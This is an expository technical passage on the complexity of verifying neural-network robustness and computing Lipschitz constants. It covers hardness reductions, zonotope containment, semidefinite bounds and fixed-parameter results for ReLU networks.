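A verifier that reports a network as robust may also output a proof, so that users need not trust its code. If every robust network had a proof of polynomial length, checkable in polynomial time, robustness would be in NP as well as coNP. Every problem in coNP reduces to robustness, so NP and coNP would then be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

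If NP ≠ coNP, some robust networks therefore have no short proof of robustness in any fixed format, so even an unlimited search would not find one. NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, but the converse is not known to hold. The same limit applies to short proofs that an ∞→1 norm is below a given threshold. Semidefinite relaxations give short proofs of upper bounds on that norm, but these bounds can be too large to show that it is below the threshold.

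In *Reluplex*, a proof of robustness is a tree. Each branching point splits on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and linear arithmetic rules out a counterexample at each leaf. With k ReLUs, the tree can have 2^k leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that Marabou's proof trees could be exponential in the number of neurons. Neither statement proves that any network needs a tree that large.

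A simple example shows that some do, at least for a common type of tree. Take n inputs between −1 and 1, and let the rival's score be the sum over all inputs of

max(0, x_i) − ½ max(0, 2x_i).

Each term is always 0, and the task is to prove that the score stays below 1/2. Suppose each leaf fixes some of the ReLUs and relaxes the others, so that a relaxed ReLU's output may lie anywhere between max(0, z) and the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. If a leaf fixes neither ReLU of x_i, then at x_i = 0 the relaxation allows their outputs to be 1/2 and 0, which gives a score of 1/2, so the leaf cannot prove the bound. Every leaf must therefore fix at least one ReLU for each input, which also fixes that input's sign. There are 2^n combinations of signs and no leaf covers two of them, so the tree has at least 2^n leaves, more than a billion for 30 inputs.

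The claim has a one-line proof because the two ReLUs for each input cancel. So the exponential bound applies to trees with this relaxation, and a verifier that treated the two ReLUs together would avoid it. If NP ≠ coNP, however, some networks have no short proofs, whatever method the verifier uses.

### Is the output ever positive?

The norm of Ax is positive for some x exactly when A has a nonzero entry, which is easy to check. Froese and colleagues proved in 2024 that it is NP-hard to decide whether the output of a network with one hidden layer and output weights of both signs is ever positive. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof that uses far fewer inputs.

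Their basic component is a spike made of three ReLUs:

8 max(0, t + 1/8) − 16 max(0, t) + 8 max(0, t − 1/8).

This function is 1 at t = 0, falls to 0 at t = ±1/8, and stays at 0 beyond those points. It is not convex, so no norm has this shape.

The reduction starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours. It is NP-hard to decide whether the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, meaning k vertices that are all joined to one another. Each vertex is labelled with a whole number from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The network has one input per colour. For each vertex, it adds a spike where the input for the vertex's colour equals its label. For each edge, it adds a spike, twice as wide, where the sum of the inputs for the two vertices' colours equals the sum of their labels, which identifies the edge because no other pair has that sum.

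If the graph has a clique of this kind, setting the inputs to the labels of its vertices brings k vertex spikes and k(k − 1)/2 edge spikes to full height. If the graph has no such clique, at least one colour or one pair of colours contributes nothing at every input. The network subtracts a constant at the output, so it computes a function g that reaches 1 if there is such a clique and never exceeds 0 otherwise.

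The network for g needs biases to put the spikes in the right places. Froese and colleagues remove the biases by adding one more input, y. In the hidden layer, a bias b becomes a weight b on y. At the output, b becomes b|y|, which takes two more ReLUs. The new network h has no biases, and h(x, 1) = g(x).

Multiplying every input of a bias-free network by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the value of every unit by λ, so

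h(λx, λy) = λh(x, y).

For positive y, h(x, y) = y · g(x/y), which has the same sign as g at x/y. For negative y, h(x, y) = h(−x, −y) by the construction of the spikes, so these inputs add no new output values. At y = 0, all three ReLUs of each spike switch at the same place and cancel, so h is 0. The network h therefore has a positive output somewhere exactly when g does, and the problem is NP-hard even if all biases are zero.

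### Zonotopes

For a bias-free network with one hidden layer, the question has a geometric equivalent. Each output weight can be rescaled to 1 or −1 by moving its absolute value inside the ReLU, since λ max(0, w·x) = max(0, λw·x) for positive λ. The term max(0, w·x) is the largest value of v·x as v ranges over the line segment from 0 to w. A sum of such terms is the largest value of v·x as v ranges over the sum of the segments, which is a zonotope.

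Let Z⁺ be the zonotope of the units with output weight 1 and Z⁻ that of the units with output weight −1. Then

f(x) = max over v in Z⁺ of v·x − max over v in Z⁻ of v·x.

If Z⁻ contains Z⁺, the second maximum is never smaller than the first, so f is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates that point from Z⁻, and f is positive in a direction perpendicular to it. Proving that the output is never positive is therefore the same as proving that one zonotope contains another, a problem that also comes up in robotics and control.

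In the plane, for instance, let Z⁻ be the unit square, made from the segments from 0 to (1, 0) and from 0 to (0, 1), and let Z⁺ be the segment from 0 to (1, 1). The square contains the segment, so the network's output, max(0, x_1 + x_2) − max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2), is never positive. If the segment ends at (1, 1.5) instead, it sticks out of the top of the square, and the new network's output at x = (0, 1) is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

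Similarly, the ∞→1 norm of A is at most b exactly when the l_1 ball of radius b contains the zonotope made from the segments joining −a_i to a_i, where the a_i are the rows of A. The outer shape is always an l_1 ball for the norm, but it can be any zonotope for a network. Kulmburg and Althoff showed in 2021 that zonotope containment also amounts to maximising a norm, but one defined by a zonotope. Network verification therefore covers more than the l_p norms mainly because a network's weights can specify the norm as well as the matrix.

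### No perturbation norm is easy

In the previous section, verification over an l_1 ball was easy for the networks built from absolute values and became hard only with extra layers. The bias-free network h shows that one hidden layer is enough to make verification over an l_1 ball hard.

If h is positive at some point z, it is also positive at every positive multiple of z, and every ball around the origin contains some of these multiples. Suppose the graph has two vertices of different colours, labelled 1 and 2, with an edge between them. Then h(1, 2, 1) = 1. The point (1, 2, 1) has l_1 length 4, so dividing it by 40 gives a point in the l_1 ball of radius 0.1. That point is (0.025, 0.05, 0.025), and h is 0.025 there. Without the edge, h is zero or negative everywhere.

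This becomes a robustness question if h is the rival's score, the origin is the original input, and the correct class has a small constant score b, such as 0.0125 in the example. For a general graph, the size of the labels shows how small b must be, and b needs only polynomially many digits. If the graph has a clique, the l_1 ball contains an adversarial example, and so does every other l_p ball of the same radius, since it contains the l_1 ball. If the graph has no clique, the margin is at least b at every input, so the network is robust on all of these balls. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for every l_p ball, including l_1, even for networks with one hidden layer and no biases except the constant b.

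Checking the corners of the l_1 ball does not reveal whether the graph has a clique. At a corner, only one input is nonzero. If that input is y, all the spikes are at zero and h is negative. If it is any other input, then y = 0 and h is 0. This holds for every graph with at least two colours. Froese and colleagues had concluded more generally in 2024 that verifying one-hidden-layer networks is hard on every input set that contains an open set, so the difficulty comes from the network rather than the shape of the set.

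### No factor is achievable

Since h is 0 at the origin, its maximum on any ball around the origin is either 0 or positive. An algorithm with approximation factor α would return a number between 1/α of the maximum and the maximum. That number is positive exactly when the maximum is, so the algorithm would determine whether the graph has a clique, however large α is. Froese and colleagues state that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a network within any multiplicative factor over any region bounded by linear inequalities, which includes l_1 and l_infinity balls.

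No operator norm in the earlier table is as hard to approximate as this. Even for the 4→4 norm, a fast algorithm gets within a factor of about n^{25/128}. The network problem is harder because the output can be a small remainder after large terms cancel. If the units with positive weights add up to 1,000 and those with negative weights subtract 999, an error of 1 percent in either total is about ten times the size of the result. In ||Ax||_1, the terms being summed are absolute values, so they can't cancel each other.

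The result depends on where zero is. Before the constant is subtracted, the spikes for k = 3 reach a total of 6 if there is a clique and at most 5 if there is not, so an algorithm would need an approximation factor below 1.2 to tell the two cases apart. The choice of zero can be arbitrary for a general function, but not for a margin, because the prediction changes where the margin crosses zero.

### The smallest adversarial perturbation

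A verifier might instead estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the networks built from absolute values, this distance is b/||A||, where ||A|| is the relevant norm, so an estimate of the norm gives an equally good estimate of the distance.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for general ReLU networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest l_1 perturbation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. Here n is the number of neurons, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

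The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. Approximating the smallest number of sets within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard. The network has one input per set, and the original input is all zeros. Raising an input to 1 selects its set, so the l_1 size of the perturbation is the number of sets selected. The prediction changes when the selected sets contain every element.

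As in the 3-SAT reduction, fractional inputs are the main difficulty, because half of one set and half of another might together count as covering an element. With d sets, Weng and colleagues pass each input u through

max(0, u − 1 + 1/d) − max(0, 1/d − u),

which is positive only if u is above 1 − 1/d. The network then takes, for each element, the maximum over the sets that contain it, and finally the minimum over all elements. The output is positive only if every element belongs to a set whose input is almost 1. The perturbation's size is then at least 1 − 1/d times the number of sets in some cover, so using fractions saves almost nothing.

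The theorem covers only l_1 distance and counts each maximum or minimum as a single node. Building these from ReLUs takes more units and layers. The factor is still proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, but the constant may be smaller than 1. Froese and colleagues note that the proof needs networks with an unbounded number of layers. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Weng and colleagues also showed that even algorithms with certain subexponential running times cannot achieve the factor.

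The network h leads to a stronger result with a single hidden layer. Suppose we take the robustness question above, with radius ε, and add the unit max(0, x_1 − R) to the rival's score for some large R. If the graph has a clique, there is still an adversarial example within distance ε. If it has none, h is never positive and the new unit is zero until x_1 exceeds R, so the nearest adversarial example is more than R away. There is one slightly beyond R on the x_1 axis, where h is 0. An algorithm that approximated the distance to the nearest adversarial example within a factor of R/ε could therefore distinguish the two cases. R can be as large as 2^n, which adds only n binary digits to one bias. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to approximate the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation within even an exponentially large factor, in any l_p norm.

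## Is a network's Lipschitz constant any easier to compute?

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, and any upper bound on it proves robustness for inputs with a large enough margin. For networks with one hidden layer and l_infinity perturbations, a standard upper bound is half an ∞→1 norm, so a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate that bound to within a factor of 1.78. The resulting proofs cover fewer inputs than an exact verifier would.

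### From a slope to a certificate

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of a margin over the ball of radius ε around x_0, with input changes measured in the ball's norm. Moving from x_0 to any other point in the ball lowers the margin by at most Lε, so if the margin at x_0 is larger than Lε, it stays positive throughout the ball.

A verifier can also use a global constant, which covers all inputs. It is at least as large as the local one, but the verifier computes it only once and then needs one multiplication and one comparison for each new image.

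For the triangle network, this certificate gives the same answer as exact verification. The rival's score |x_1 − x_2| + |x_2 − x_3| + |x_3 − x_1| has Lipschitz constant 4 for l_infinity changes, so the certificate requires b > 4ε, which is also the condition for robustness. Suppose instead that the network adds this sum to the margin rather than subtracting it. The margin is then never below b, so the network is robust for every positive b. But the Lipschitz constant is still 4, so the certificate fails when ε = 0.1 and b = 0.35. It fails because the constant measures how fast the margin can change in either direction, while only a decrease matters for robustness.

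A margin can also be steep in only a small part of the ball. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function 1 − max(0, 10x − 9.5) is 1 at the centre and never falls below 0.5. Its slope is −10 for x above 0.95, so Lε is 10 and the certificate fails again. Even a program that computed Lipschitz constants exactly would therefore be an incomplete verifier.

### The steepest linear piece

A ReLU network is linear on each of its regions, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm among the Jacobians of those linear pieces:

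L = the maximum of ||J||_{p→q} over all regions,

where l_p measures the inputs and l_q the outputs. To see why, follow the straight line from x to y. On each piece, the output changes by at most ||J||_{p→q} times the length of that part of the line, and adding up the parts gives at most L times the whole length. Conversely, a short step inside the steepest region, in the direction its Jacobian stretches most, achieves the ratio L. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved a version of this formula for arbitrary norms and for every Lipschitz function, whether or not it is piecewise linear.

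A linear network x ↦ Wx has only one region. If its inputs are measured in l_infinity and its outputs in l_1, its Lipschitz constant is ||W||_{∞→1}, so computing that norm is a special case of computing Lipschitz constants. When a network has a single output, such as a margin, each region's Jacobian is one row and its norm is a dual norm, which is easy to compute, so the difficulty comes from the number of regions.

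As in the triangle network, software that sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0 can return a slope that the network doesn't have in any region. The error can also make the slope too large. For example, 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, but the PyTorch library returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for almost all choices of weights and biases, such errors cannot occur.

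### A norm over on/off patterns

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output,

f(x) = vᵀ max(0, Wx + b).

Its gradient is the sum of v_i w_i over the units that are on, where w_i is the i-th row of W. Let t be the on/off pattern, with t_i = 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and let diag(v) be the matrix with the entries of v on its diagonal. The gradient is then Wᵀ diag(v) t, and the Lipschitz constant for l_infinity perturbations is at most

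max ||Wᵀ diag(v) t||_1 over all t in {0, 1}^m.

This resembles the ∞→1 norm of the matrix G = Wᵀ diag(v), except that the entries of t are 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, convert one into the other. Write t = (s + **1**)/2, where s is a sign vector and **1** is the vector of all ones. Then

Gt = ½(Gs + G**1**).

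Now multiply the fixed term G**1** by one more sign, τ. This does not change the maximum, because reversing s and τ together leaves the length the same, so any value reached with τ = −1 is also reached with τ = 1. The vector Gs + τG**1** is the product of a sign vector with the matrix (G, G**1**), which is G with one extra column, the sum of all the others. Therefore

max ||Gt||_1 = ½ ||(G, G**1**)||_{∞→1}.

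For example, the network max(0, x_1 + x_2) − max(0, x_1 − x_2) has a matrix G with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Turning on the first unit, the second unit or both gives the gradients (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 2), each with l_1 norm 2. Adding the extra column (0, 2) to G gives a matrix with ∞→1 norm 4, and half of that is again 2.

For other l_p perturbations, the output norm in this formula becomes l_{p*}, the dual of l_p. With l_2 perturbations, the bound is half of an ∞→2 norm, which a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate to within a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. For p strictly between 1 and 2, p* is above 2, and no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant factor unless P = NP. At p = 1 the problem is easy, because an algorithm can treat each coordinate of the gradient separately, turning on only the units that push it in one direction.

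### Patterns that no input produces

The maximum runs over all 2^m formal patterns, but some of them may not occur at any input. In the triangle network, no image has x_1 > x_2, x_2 > x_3 and x_3 > x_1, so the corresponding pattern never occurs. Including it doesn't change the maximum, because its gradient is zero and the largest formal gradient, of length 4, comes from a pattern that does occur.

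Impossible patterns can also make the bound useless. The earlier example network with exponentially large proof trees sums max(0, x_i) − ½ max(0, 2x_i) over n inputs. Its output is always zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0. The two units for each input always switch together, but a formal pattern can have one on and the other off, which gives a slope of 1 or −1 for that input. The formal bound is therefore n.

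The formula omits the biases, although they help determine which patterns occur. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the omission does not affect the global constant, because Wx + b can then take any value and every pattern occurs somewhere. But the input that produces the steepest pattern may lie far outside the ball around x_0, or may not be a valid image. The bound can then be much larger than the local Lipschitz constant, which is what matters for certifying x_0.

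### Semidefinite bounds in practice

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bounded the maximum over formal patterns with a semidefinite relaxation. It replaces the unknown signs with vectors, as the relaxation of the ∞→1 norm does. The programme depends on the weights but not on the image, so solving it once for each pair of classes is enough for the whole test set. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 500 hidden units, each programme took about ten minutes, and all 45 pairs took about eight hours.

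They also trained networks to have small bounds. In the relaxation's dual problem, every choice of a vector c gives a valid upper bound on the original maximum. Training adjusts c together with the weights, and each step requires computing the largest eigenvalues of some matrices rather than fully solving a semidefinite programme. This provides a certificate throughout training, and the final one was almost as good as the one obtained by solving the semidefinite programmes completely.

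The resulting network misclassified 4.2 percent of unperturbed MNIST test images. Projected gradient attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 raised the error to about 15 percent, and the certificate proved that no attack within that limit could raise it above 35 percent. The worst-case error therefore lies between about 15 and 35 percent.

The certificates worked poorly on networks trained in other ways. An adversarially trained network of the same size had an error of 11 percent under attack, but its certified error was far higher. Raghunathan and colleagues also compared their method with a linear-programming certificate by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. Each certificate gave a useful error bound on the network trained for it: 35 percent for the semidefinite method and 26 percent for the linear one. When they swapped the networks, the bounds rose to 93 and 99 percent. A poor bound may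 therefore be due more to the method than to the network.

Raghunathan and colleagues presented the relaxation without a guarantee on its accuracy. Wang and colleagues showed that it gives the same value as the relaxation of ½||(G, G**1**)||_{∞→1}, so by Grothendieck's inequality it overestimates the formal bound by at most a factor of K_G. This guarantee does not limit the error from impossible activation patterns or from replacing the worst-case margin by a slope.

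They measured the bound on MNIST networks with one hidden layer, for l_infinity perturbations and the score of a single class. The table compares it with an exhaustive search over formal patterns, with the product of the layers' norms, and with the largest gradient at 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Hidden units | Random inputs | All patterns | Semidefinite bound | Product of norms | Time for the semidefinite bound |
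|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.76 | 134.76 | 142.19 | 411.90 | 21.5 s |
| 16 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 578.54 | 22.3 s |
| 64 | 253.89 | too slow | 287.60 | 1,207.70 | 31.7 s |
| 256 | 306.98 | too slow | 425.04 | 2,697.38 | 70.9 s |

For the two smallest networks, the relaxation overestimates the formal maximum by about 6 percent, far less than K_G allows. The random search reached the same maximum, so the steepest formal pattern occurs at real inputs. For 256 units, the semidefinite bound is 38 percent above the best gradient found, but the table does not show how much of that gap comes from the sampling. LiPopt, a competing method based on polynomial optimisation, took 45 minutes to give a bound of about 1,012 for this network.

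Even an accurate bound on the Lipschitz constant may be too large to certify much robustness. A constant of 425 allows the score to change by as much as 42.5 when each pixel changes by 0.1. Training the network to have a small constant, as Raghunathan and colleagues did, is one way to get useful certificates.

Later methods have tried to reduce the losses that Grothendieck's inequality does not cover. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), also by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, introduced a relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth and obtained meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), Ebihara, Dai and colleagues bounded the local constant and derived a test that can confirm when the bound is exact. Their semidefinite programmes were intractable for networks with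 hundreds of ReLUs, so they first built a smaller network that computes the same function near the chosen input. In 2026 Cao and colleagues studied the related problem of maximising a norm over a zonotope and gave an approximation algorithm that is efficient when the input has few dimensions.

### Hardness of the true constant

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, as the networks built from absolute values show. The function ||A(x − x_0)||_1 has Lipschitz constant ||A||_{p→1} for l_p perturbations, both globally and on any ball around x_0. An algorithm for Lipschitz constants would therefore compute these norms, which is NP-hard for every p above 1. Approximating the Lipschitz constant is likewise at least as hard as approximating the norm. For l_infinity perturbations, it is NP-hard within any fixed factor below K_G by Raghavendra and Steurer's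 theorem, which relies on the Unique Games Conjecture.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, gave an earlier proof for l_2 by reduction from the NP-hard problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube. Their network has output weights of 1, so its gradient is Wᵀt, with squared l_2 length t·WWᵀt. They choose W to make this the quadratic function in the original problem. The rows of W are linearly independent, so every pattern t occurs and the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the maximum.

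For l_1 perturbations, the Lipschitz constant of the absolute-value networks is easy to compute, and so is the maximum over formal patterns. But Froese and colleagues proved that computing the true Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard for every l_p, including l_1. For l_1, the difficulty is therefore in determining which patterns some input produces.

Their proof reuses the network of spikes that detects a clique with one vertex of each colour. Let T be the number of colours plus the number of pairs of colours. A new input y shifts all the other inputs by Ty. If there is a clique, one spike for every colour and every pair is rising just below the clique's labels, and each contributes 8T to the slope in the direction of y, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If there is no clique, then at any given input at least one colour or pair contributes nothing, and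 the constant is at most 8T² − 8. With three colours, T is 6 and the two bounds are 288 and 280. Their ratio approaches 1 as T grows, so this proof rules out exact computation but not a rough estimate.

With two hidden layers, even a rough estimate is also hard to compute. Jordan and Dimakis proved this for the l_1 and l_infinity norms by a reduction from maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest group of vertices with no edges among them. Their network has one input per vertex. A small subnetwork for each vertex switches on only when that vertex's input is near 1 and its neighbours' inputs are near −1, so two neighbours can never be on together. Each active subnetwork adds 1 to the gradient's norm, so the Lipschitz constant equals the size of the largest independent set. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of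 N^{1−c} for any fixed c > 0, where N is the size of the network's description. Jordan and Dimakis assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but P ≠ NP is enough because approximating independent set this closely is NP-hard.

Froese and colleagues' work implies that the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to approximate within any factor, for every l_p norm. The network h has a positive output for some input exactly when a graph contains the required clique. Suppose its output is passed through one more ReLU. If there is no clique, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If there is one, the constant is positive. An estimate within any factor would therefore distinguish the two cases. The same argument does not work for networks with one hidden layer, because a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether such a network is zero everywhere.

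### Multiplying the layers' norms

Multiplying the operator norms of the weight matrices gives an upper bound that is much easier to compute. The bound holds because a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. For l_2, each factor is the largest singular value of a weight matrix. For l_infinity inputs and one output, we can use the l_infinity norm on every hidden layer too, so each factor is the largest row sum of absolute values.

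The triangle network shows how loose this bound can be. Its first layer has ∞→∞ norm 2 and its six output weights have l_1 norm 6, so the bound is 12, while the true Lipschitz constant is 4. Measuring the hidden layer in l_1 reduces the bound to 8, but this requires the first layer's ∞→1 norm, which is NP-hard to compute in general.

The product is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most, after the ReLUs have removed some of its coordinates, is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest, every ReLU layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, so the product is about 97 times too large.

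Trained networks showed large errors too. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search gives a good estimate of the true l_2 constant. The product was 33 with four layers and 19,248 with ten, while the grid estimates were 6.6 and 17.1. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million. Their method, SeqLip, accounts for on/off patterns between pairs of neighbouring layers, and its estimate for AlexNet was 5.5 million. This figure is not a guaranteed upper bound, because on large layers SeqLip searches for the worst pattern by gradient ascent, which can miss it.

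Wang and colleagues extended their semidefinite method to deeper networks, but the extension lacks the K_G guarantee. For an eight-layer network with 64 units per hidden layer, it lowered the bound from 82 million to 8,327 in five and a half minutes. The largest gradient they found by sampling was 1,131.

Jordan and Dimakis measured such errors against exact values. Their program, LipMIP, encodes both the network and the computation of its gradient as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, here the ones that record which ReLUs are on. For networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average to find the local constant on an l_infinity ball of radius 0.1. Allowing the on/off variables to take fractional values cut the time to 0.2 seconds but gave an upper bound that was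 39 percent too high. The product of the norms was 213 percent too high, and the largest gradient at random points was 42 percent too low. On networks trained on synthetic data, the fractional version was 362 percent too high and the product almost 1,000 percent too high.

Exact values also let them check how training affects the constant. In their experiment, it rose as training went on. An l_2 penalty on the weights made it larger than training with no penalty did, though such a penalty might be expected to keep it down. Adversarial training reduced it most.

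## Which kinds of network are easier or harder to verify exactly?

Exact verification takes polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of inputs and layers. It is also manageable when only a few ReLUs can switch near the input being checked. Most other restrictions help less. Verification stays hard when every layer has only four units or when random noise disturbs all the weights, and some questions stay hard even for convex networks. Verification can be harder still in models that allow for rounding or repeated use of the network, and for one of these models no algorithm exists.

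### Few inputs

With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a line, and three lines cut the plane into at most seven pieces. In general, n units cut a d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d pieces. The first layer is linear within each piece, so the second layer's units also switch along flat boundaries there and cut each piece into at most about n^d smaller ones. A network with ℓ layers, the last a linear output, and with n units in each hidden layer therefore has at most about n^{(ℓ−1)d} linear pieces.

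Froese and colleagues turn this count into an exact verifier that lists the pieces layer by layer and discards combinations of on/off states that no input produces. It then solves one linear programme per piece and rival class to find the rival's largest lead. The running time is n^{(ℓ−1)d} times a polynomial. The list also gives the Lipschitz constant, since each piece has a single gradient.

A network with one hidden layer of n = 100 units and d = 3 inputs has at most 166,751 pieces. Checking them all takes under three minutes if each linear programme takes a thousandth of a second. A second hidden layer of 100 units raises the limit to about 28 billion pieces, which would take most of a year to check at the same speed. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, one hidden layer of 100 units can have up to 2^100 pieces (about 10^30), one for each on/off pattern of the units. This limit is lower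 than the formula's 100^784, and it can be reached because there are more inputs than units. Checking that many pieces would take about 4 × 10^19 years.

In a running time like n^d, the exponent of n grows with the number of inputs, d. A running time of 2^d · n² would be far better. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, n^d is 10^30, while 2^d · n² is about 10^9. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where N is the size of the instance, f can be any function, and c does not depend on d.

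To show that a problem probably has no such algorithm, complexity theorists usually compare it with the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another, with k as the parameter. Trying every group of k vertices takes about N^k steps, and most theorists believe that no algorithm solves the clique problem in time f(k) · N^c. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for the clique problem. The assumption that the clique problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm, written FPT ≠ W[1], is stronger than P ≠ NP.

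Reductions from Max-Cut or 3-SAT use one input for every vertex or variable, so they do not show that networks with few inputs are hard to verify. The network of spikes described earlier needs only k + 1 inputs to detect a clique with one vertex of each of k colours, however large the graph is. If exact verification were fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d, detecting these cliques would be fixed-parameter tractable in k. Exact verification is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d, even for networks with one hidden layer, and so is computing the Lipschitz constant.

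Froese and colleagues also proved a sharper bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If ETH holds, no verifier for networks of fixed depth can run in time f(d) · N^{o(d)}, where o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d, so listing the pieces is close to the best possible method. Because OpenAI refuted ETH, as described earlier with the 2→4 norm, this bound needs a different assumption. The reduction behind it does not depend on ETH, and it would turn a verifier with a much smaller exponent into an algorithm that finds k-cliques with a much smaller exponent. The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on ETH either.

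Adding layers raises the problem's level of hardness in the hierarchy of classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on. Each class allows logical formulas with one more alternation between "and" and "or" than the class before it. A ReLU layer can evaluate one level of "and"s or "or"s at once, and Froese and colleagues use this to show that verifying a network with t hidden layers is W[t]-hard in d. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

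Some questions about low-dimensional networks are easier than verification. For one hidden layer, deciding whether two different inputs can produce the same output takes time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in the network's size, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d. With two hidden layers, it becomes hard in the same way as verification.

### Convex networks

In an input-convex network, every weight after the first layer is non-negative. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights, or passing one through a ReLU, gives another convex function, so the output is convex in the input.

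Whether this helps depends on the direction in which the verifier has to optimise. If the margin is convex, the verifier has to minimise a convex function, which one linear programme can do for l_1 or l_infinity perturbations. The programme replaces each ReLU output max(0, z) with a variable y constrained by y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Since the later weights are non-negative, lowering y never raises the margin, so some optimal solution has every y equal to max(0, z). If instead the rival's score is convex and the correct class has a constant score, the verifier has to maximise a convex function, as it does for the Max-Cut networks.

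Even deciding whether a network computes a convex function can be difficult if some weights in later layers are negative. With one hidden layer, a program can check this by grouping the units that switch along the same boundary and testing whether each group bends the function upwards. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

The Lipschitz constant involves a maximum whichever way the margin points, so convexity does not remove the difficulty there. It does simplify the problem. For a general network with one hidden layer, maximising over all on/off patterns gives only an upper bound, because some patterns may never occur. For a convex one the bound is exact. After moving the output weights inside the ReLUs, the gradient on each piece is the sum of the weight vectors w_i of the units that are on. The sums for all patterns, possible or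 not, lie in the zonotope

Z = the sum of the segments from 0 to w_i.

A norm is convex, so its maximum over Z occurs at a corner. Each corner is the furthest point of Z in some direction x, and it is the sum of exactly those w_i with w_i·x > 0. Far enough out in direction x, the biases no longer matter and the units with these weights are the ones that are on, so the corner is a gradient of the network. The Lipschitz constant for l_p perturbations is therefore the largest l_q norm of any point in Z, where l_q is the dual of l_p.

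Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the network

f(x) = max(0, x_2) + max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_1 + x_2).

Its zonotope is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). Six of the eight on/off patterns give these corners. No input produces the other two patterns, with only the third unit on or only the third unit off, which both give the point (1, 1) in the middle of the hexagon. The corner (2, 2) has the largest norm, so the Lipschitz constant is 4 for l_infinity perturbations, 2√2 for l_2 and 2 for l_1.

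This is another operator norm problem. If G is the d × n matrix whose columns are the w_i, the points of Z are the vectors Gt with every entry of t between 0 and 1. If the entries of t ranged from −1 to 1 instead, the largest l_q length would be the ∞→q norm of G. Adding the sum of the columns as an extra column, as before, converts one version into the other. In the example, the extra column is (2, 2) and the enlarged matrix has ∞→1 norm 8, so the largest l_1 length in Z is half of that, or 4. A low-dimensional convex network therefore corresponds to a matrix with few rows and many columns, and how hard its norm is to compute depends on q.

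| Perturbations | Norm to maximise over the zonotope | Exact computation with n units and d inputs |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | l_infinity | polynomial time |
| l_infinity | l_1 | about 2^d evaluations of the network |
| l_p with 1 < p < ∞ | l_q with 1 < q < ∞ | about n^{d−1} corners to list; W[1]-hard for every rational q |

For q = 1, the l_1 length of a vector z is the largest value of σ·z over all sign vectors σ. For a fixed σ, the largest value of σ·z over the zonotope is the sum of max(0, σ·w_i), which is the network's output at σ with the biases removed. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest of these outputs over the 2^d corners of the cube. In the example it is f(1, 1) = 4. With 20 inputs and 1,000 units, this takes about a million evaluations, whereas the zonotope can have about 10^40 corners. Froese and colleagues extend this method to convex networks of any depth by solving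 a linear programme for each sign vector. For l_1 perturbations, 2d linear programmes are enough.

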